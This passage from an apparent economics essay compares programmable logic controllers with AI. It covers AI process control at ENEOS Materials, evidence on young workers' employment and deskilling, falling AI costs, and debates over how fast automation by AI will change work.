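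For 35 days from 17 January 2022, the AI ran the process with no operator taking over and no off-specification product. At the old rate, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. Over the following year, the AI handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control had. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023 (Yokogawa (2023)). By 2026 it had been running for more than four years, with normal shutdowns for maintenance.

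These results come from Yokogawa, which sponsored the article, and from a manager at ENEOS Materials who spoke at Yokogawa's user conference. The four years of use are more convincing than the energy figure, because a plant is unlikely to keep a controller that long if it spoils the product. The 40 per cent figure compares the AI with hand control, so it does not show that the AI beats a well-designed conventional controller. The company did not want to replace controllers that already worked well. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* likewise describes the process as previously difficult to automate.

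The AI took over an operator's judgement, much as Monsanto's computer did at its ammonia plant in the early 1960s. Neither company has published figures on staffing. The operators can still take back control, but they no longer make these adjustments every 15 minutes, so Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without practice applies to them.

### Young workers and AI

Economists have better data on occupations in which many people use LLMs, such as software development and customer service. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Between late 2022 and July 2025, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6 per cent, while the number of older workers in those occupations grew by 6 to 9 per cent.

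Problems at an employer unrelated to AI could cause such a fall, so the economists also compared occupations within the same firms. Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI still fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them, and were not apparent where they mostly used it as an aid.

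The main objection is that American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and technology firms that had overhired during the pandemic were already cutting back. The result held when the economists left out technology firms and computer jobs, which weakens this objection but does not remove it.

Studies of the whole workforce have found much smaller effects. Gimbel and colleagues (2025), at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, found no clear disruption to the mix of American occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of pay and hours. Workers reported saving about 3 per cent of their time on average, but the economists detected no effect on earnings or hours.

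Both sets of results could be right. If people under 26 hold a tenth of the jobs in an occupation, a 13 per cent fall in their employment removes 1.3 per cent of its jobs, which would be hard to detect in a national survey. The Danish study followed people who already had jobs, so it could not detect losses among people whom firms never hired.

Two other studies also suggest that AI is affecting hiring. Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 American firms. They found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI relative to those that didn't, mainly because the adopters hired fewer people. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at the AI developer Anthropic, found no rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. Young people seemed to be starting jobs in exposed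 occupations less often, but that estimate was barely statistically significant.

### Call centres: a global fall and Philippine growth

Call centres are a useful test because chatbots can do much of the work. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs (October 2026) reports that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

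In the Philippines, one of the largest suppliers of these services, call-centre employment has by contrast nearly doubled, reaching 2 million between 2016 and 2025, according to a Fortune article summarised in Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that, according to the Philippine industry association, its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

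One explanation is that AI makes it easier to move jobs abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade across borders when language is less of a barrier. The article cites research finding that an early translation feature on eBay raised international exports by 17.5 per cent. If AI helps a worker in Manila serve customers in Ohio, the Philippines can gain jobs while the world total falls. Others, including Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist at Cornell, think call centres survive because of AI's weaknesses. If so, Philippine jobs would be at greater risk as AI improves.

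The Philippine figures also cover more than telephone work, because the association counts firms that handle accounts and other office tasks for clients. Growth may be slowing. The industry nearly doubled in nine years, which means it grew by an average of at least 7 per cent or so a year, while 60,000 new jobs in an industry of 2 million is growth of about 3 per cent. The two figures may not count exactly the same firms, so they are only weak evidence of a slowdown.

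### How many firms use AI

Effects on employment also depend on how widely firms use AI. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, the share of firms that used AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4 per cent in late 2023 to about 10 per cent two years later. The share jumped to 17 or 18 per cent when the bureau widened the question to cover any business function, and most of that jump must have come from the new wording.

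Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, counts only firms with at least ten workers. It found that 13.5 per cent of them used AI in 2024 and 20 per cent in 2025. In 2025 about 17 per cent of small firms used AI, compared with 55 per cent of large ones.

These figures are hard to compare with the roughly 30 per cent of surveyed American factories that had a PLC after two decades. A firm can count as an AI user if one department uses a chatbot, but a factory had to buy a PLC, wire it in and program it. AI's faster spread on these measures therefore does not mean that it has changed as much work as PLCs did.

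### What happens to skill

The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI that highlights suspicious growths on the screen. They measured how often the 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

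| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the same three months | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors had long experience, yet within months their unaided detection rate fell by about a fifth. One would expect this if they had come to rely on the AI to point things out.

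The last row of the table shows that even with the AI switched on, the doctors found fewer adenomas than they had before it arrived, so something besides their skill may also have changed. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly three-quarters more than in the first, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed between the two periods. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it cannot separate these causes from a loss of skill.

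*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on learning, in which 52 mostly junior software developers did a programming task with unfamiliar tools. Half of them could use an AI assistant. In a test afterwards, without AI, that group scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent, with the widest gap in questions on finding faults. The AI users did not finish the task significantly faster. Those who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who just had it write the code. The experiment covered a single short task and cannot show whether the gap would last.

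AI can also shift work to a different stage. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

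These are scientists' own estimates, and Google sells AI, but ABB's figures for control programs fit the same pattern. Koziolek and colleagues estimate that an engineer who uses the tool has about 48 minutes of work left on each section of a plant, 43 of them for checking.

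## How far controllers are a guide to automation by AI

PLCs created the work of writing control programs, and AI can now do much of that work. Electricians who lost rewiring work to PLCs could take up programming, but it is less clear what programmers could take up if AI does the programming. Writers who compare AI with earlier machines disagree on this question, on how fast AI will spread, and on who will decide how firms use it.

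### The case for slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" despite their large effects. Researchers first invent a method, then companies build products with it, people start to use them, and finally organisations change how they work. A sudden breakthrough in methods may not make organisations change any faster.

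Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electrification of factories. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for measured productivity. The gains came once owners had reorganised their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. They also point out that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so each firm may have to learn how to make such changes for itself. Plants whose wiring no longer matches the drawings are a good example.

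*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that better AI would not remove such obstacles, because they lie outside the AI. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, thinks predictions of slower change are based on the wrong adopters, because the boldest users set the pace. A hospital that bought one of the older tools for predicting sepsis needed a formal decision, IT staff and training sessions, whereas a doctor can simply open a chatbot. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The group concedes that industry has higher barriers, especially where firms would need robots or refitted factories.

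That concession matters here because a refinery operator can ask a chatbot about an alarm without anyone's permission, but cannot connect it to a steam valve. The case for slow change is therefore strongest in the plants that controllers run, and weaker in offices. Even in factories, though, a firm that has not adopted AI can lose orders to a bolder competitor.

Narayanan and Kapoor also use factories as a precedent for jobs. Much factory work is now monitoring lines, programming robots and dealing with breakdowns, and they expect a growing share of all work to be controlling AI in a similar way. The history of controllers supports them on the kind of work people will do but not on how much of it there will be, since newer refineries and pipelines needed far fewer people than older ones.

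### The case that AI will take the new tasks too

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, new tasks for people can make up for the ones that machines take. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that this will continue. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that can perform every task people can.) They divide work into very small "atomistic" tasks, and at that level a new job contains no new tasks. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI, consists of deciding what one wants, typing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots.

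Ladder programming similarly involves small tasks, such as reading a requirement, choosing contacts, putting them in order and comparing the result with what the machine should do. Electricians could already do these tasks in 1969, but a PLC could not, because it only carried out rules that somebody had written. An AI system that had mastered the small tasks could do a new job as soon as a firm invented it.

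The delay between the creation of a new task and its automation matters to workers. More than fifty years passed between the first PLC and the first language models that could write working programs for one, so an electrician who learned to program PLCs in 1969 could retire before a language model could do that work. If AI could do new tasks within two years of their creation, few people would find it worth retraining.

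Korinek and Suh's model also shows how wages could fall well before machines can do everything. Every task in it is necessary, so output depends most on the tasks in short supply. Suppose there are 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers, and machines that can do as much as another 300 workers.

| Tasks machines can do | Machine capacity | Machine work available per automated task | Human work available per remaining task | Result |
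|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 300 | 5 | 2.5 | Workers are scarce and wages are high |
| 80 | 300 | 3.75 | 5 | There are too many workers for the remaining tasks |
| 80 | 900 | 11.25 | 5 | Workers are scarce again |

In the second row, some workers have to go back to tasks that machines can also do, where they can earn no more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work. Competition then pulls everyone's wages down to that level. In the third row, investment in more machines reverses the fall, which is why Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. If machines could do all 100 tasks, no amount of investment would make workers scarce again.

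The model does not predict which of these situations will occur. Wages rise indefinitely if there are always enough tasks too complex to automate, and collapse if human tasks have a maximum complexity that machines reach. The results in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) also depend on its assumptions. Labour's share of income settles at about 40 per cent if no new human tasks appear, and about 60 per cent if new tasks balance the automated ones.

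Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even if AI can eventually do all of today's work, people will move to tasks that machines have not yet taken, perhaps ones that do not exist today. Korinek and Suh would answer that those tasks will be made of the same small pieces as today's. This is their main disagreement, and the evidence so far is mixed. Language models already write control programs. But in a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six leading models attempted real tasks from the research group's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI struggled to learn a complex board game from experience, which is how people usually master a new job. Developers have released stronger models since.

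The history of controllers cannot show how far AI will automate work, because no PLC could have learned to program itself. Society can also decide to keep some work for people. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and the East Coast dockworkers' ban on fully automated terminals also preserves work for people.

### The case that it depends on who is in charge

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that higher productivity raises wages only if a technology makes extra workers more valuable to firms, usually by creating new tasks, and workers have enough power to claim a share. In Britain's early textile factories, output grew for decades while most workers' pay barely improved. Later in the nineteenth century, new industries created more varied jobs, and workers gained unions and votes. Acemoglu and Johnson think that since about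 1980 American firms have focused digital technology too much on cutting labour costs and monitoring workers. They want to use taxes, subsidies and a stronger voice for workers to steer AI towards tools that help people do more.

Numerical control is good evidence that people's choices shape automation, since the Air Force favoured it with funding over machines that recorded a machinist's movements. Kelley's finding that plants with similar machine tools differed in whether they let machinists program is also good evidence. The PLC fits this view less well because several firms arrived at much the same design within a couple of years. Managers therefore had more choice over who would program the controllers than anyone had over whether controllers would exist.

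The policy also requires someone to know in advance which tools will help workers. A government official in 1969 would have struggled to classify the PLC, which took rewiring work away from electricians, gave some of them programming work, and changed little for most transfer-line operators.

A few companies design the general AI models, and thousands of other firms decide how to use them. A union at one refinery has little influence over the designers, but it can bargain over staffing and surveillance. Such bargaining takes years, so Acemoglu and Johnson's hopes depend partly on AI spreading as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

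### Controllers and AI compared

| Feature | Controllers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | Sequencing, regulating and monitoring equipment | Writing, programming, analysis and much other mental work; physical work only through other machines |
| Cost of installation | Hardware, wiring, sensors, testing and often a stopped line | Often just a subscription on an existing computer; in a plant, also connections, tests and safety limits |
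| Behaviour | Follows rules that a person wrote | Learned from examples or by trial and error |
| Ease of checking | An electrician can read each rung and watch it work | People can check a program or document that AI produces, but cannot read a model's own reasons in the same way |
| Speed of improvement | Slow enough that ladder logic was still the most common PLC notation in 2007 | Fast, with steep yearly falls in the cost of a given test score |
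| Who can give instructions | People who know the notation and have access to the programming device | Anyone who can describe the job and has access to the tool |

Learned behaviour matters more when AI controls a plant directly than when it writes the controller's program. If a language model writes a ladder program, the PLC still runs explicit rules that an electrician can inspect before the machine moves. When the AI adjusts the valves itself, as at the ENEOS Materials works in Japan, engineers have no such rules to read and must rely on simulations, trial periods and limits.

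Tests can also fail to reveal what a system has learned from its data. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the hospital software company Epic, that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Among other facts, it used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually means the doctor already suspects an infection. A system for predicting pump failures could go wrong in the same way if its training records included the date a technician ordered the spare part.

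Controllers have made AI cheaper to install in the plants that have them. A refinery with a distributed control system has sensors, a network and years of stored readings, so an AI system can learn from the readings and send setpoints to the existing controllers. A workshop with hand-operated valves would have to buy most of that equipment first.

### Falling prices and adoption

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

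The price falls fastest when a score is new, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Other estimates vary widely, though even the lowest is very fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites a study that found 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on another, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 10- to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance.

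The price of AI and its adoption can change at different rates, because AI may be only a small part of what a firm pays to automate something. Suppose a plant spends $500 on AI to write a control program and $20,000 on checking, testing and lost production. A 13-fold fall in the price of the AI cuts the total by about 2 per cent. If a company instead pays 60 cents to answer a customer's question, including 50 cents for AI, the same fall cuts its cost by more than three-quarters. The customer service department would probably change much sooner than the plant.

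Cheaper AI may in time also reduce the $20,000, for example by running thousands of tests on a simulated plant, but it can do little to reduce the cost of stopping the real plant.

A low price also does not help a firm that has nothing to automate, which is probably one reason most factories in the 1993 census survey did not report having a PLC.

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely by source. The Census Bureau's figures here come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied, and from Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports an index compiled by the finance company Ramp from what firms pay AI companies. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

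| What the survey or index counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American factories with a PLC, in five industries | 1993 | 30.4% |
| American businesses that used AI for anything in the past two weeks | Autumn 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same, with 250 or more employees | Autumn 2026 | 40.7% |
| Businesses in Ramp's index that pay for AI | September 2026 | Over 50% |
| Firms in four countries that actively use AI | Early 2026 | 69% |

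AI has therefore taken about four years to reach a share of firms that PLCs took two decades to reach among factories, but a firm may be using it very little. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three. Use is deepening, though, and Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use has more than doubled.

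### Ladder logic and ordinary language

Ladder logic protected electricians partly because other people did not know it. No trade has that advantage with AI that accepts requests in ordinary language, since a supervisor, an operator or a contractor can type a request as easily as an electrician can.

Suppose an operator asks an AI tool for a program that starts a motor when someone presses Start and stops it when someone presses Stop, but doesn't mention that a broken wire on the Stop button should also stop the motor. An electrician would think of this, and a good language model very likely would too, because the rule is in textbooks. But the operator and the model may both be unaware that someone swapped two wires in that cabinet years ago and never corrected the drawing.

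AI therefore seems likely to make general knowledge of control systems less scarce, while knowledge of a particular plant keeps its value for longer. That would still weaken electricians' bargaining position, because bad documentation protects them, and an AI tool that can explain an undocumented program to a newcomer would remove part of that protection.

Process specialists may gain the most. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that more of people's work will consist of specifying what they want, because this is already a surprisingly large part of the effort when a company outsources software. In a chemical works, process specialists already write the control narratives that ABB's tool turns into programs. Such a tool could let them bypass some control engineers, much as Modicon's salesmen bypassed their customers' software departments.

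Somebody still has to notice when the program is wrong. Programming in ordinary language could leave electricians with more authority than ladder logic did if an electrician has to approve every change, but they lose that authority if the firm accepts whatever passes an automatic test. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who must approve every AI decision tend to do so without checking properly. New electricians may also find it harder to learn to spot errors if they have never written a program.

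### When the lessons carry over

| Lesson from controllers | Condition for it to apply to AI | Does the condition hold in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Firms take decades to adopt | Each use needs its own equipment, testing and reorganisation | Largely in plants; much less in office work |
| Firms cut jobs by not replacing leavers, with few layoffs | The need for labour falls no faster than people leave | Apparently in most firms so far |
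| New tasks and higher sales make up for lost jobs | People do the new tasks better or more cheaply than AI, and customers buy much more when prices fall | Uncertain for new tasks; varies by industry for sales |
| Skilled trades keep the unusual faults | Machines cannot diagnose or repair them | Yes for most hands-on repair; less and less for diagnosis from data |
| Operators lose the skill to take over | People remain the backup but rarely practise | Yes, where AI does the routine work |
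| Managers and unions shape who gets the new work | The tool allows several ways to divide the work, and workers have leverage | Yes for the tool; only some workers have leverage |

The second lesson depends most directly on speed. If a tenth of a department's staff leave every year, a firm would take six to seven years to halve the department without dismissing anyone. If AI halved the work in two years, the firm would have to lay people off or find them something else to do. So far there is little sign of this across the economy. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7 per cent of businesses in a Census Bureau survey that ended in February 2026 said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. The rest were almost evenly divided between increases and decreases.

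The third lesson could fail in some occupations and hold in others. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models a case in which AI fully automates some essential tasks and not others. In the model, workers move to the remaining tasks, where they are scarce and well paid. Skilled tradespeople at GM's Linden plant were in a similar position, but most of the plant's production workers could not get into the trades. A model in which workers move freely between tasks leaves out that obstacle.

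### Choosing a precedent to suit a conclusion

The history of controllers can be used to support opposing forecasts about AI and jobs. Oil pipelines carried increasing volumes with fewer workers, while employment at factories whose only advanced technology was the PLC grew faster than at similar plants. Neither example isolates the effect of the controllers.

The same problem affects the wider debate about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor chose electricity, which took decades to change factories, and the AI Futures Project chose chatbots in doctors' offices, which needed no installation. *AI is not normal technology* objects that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this would not make AI continuous with past technologies. This is logically correct, because a slow start is compatible with several outcomes.

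One safeguard is to choose the precedent by features that people could observe before they knew the outcome, such as what a machine costs to install and who can check its work. By that standard, the process computer at Monsanto's ammonia plant is a good match for an AI system that adjusts valves, because both make decisions that an operator used to make, within limits set by engineers. It is a poor match for a customer-service chatbot, for which the automatic telephone exchange may be a closer precedent.

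Another useful test is whether one would still use the precedent if it had turned out the other way. Someone who cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics' finding of few layoffs should be equally willing to cite the fall in the number of operatives that the same review reported. Even a carefully chosen precedent is of limited use for Korinek and Suh's question, because no earlier machine could learn new tasks soon after people invented them.
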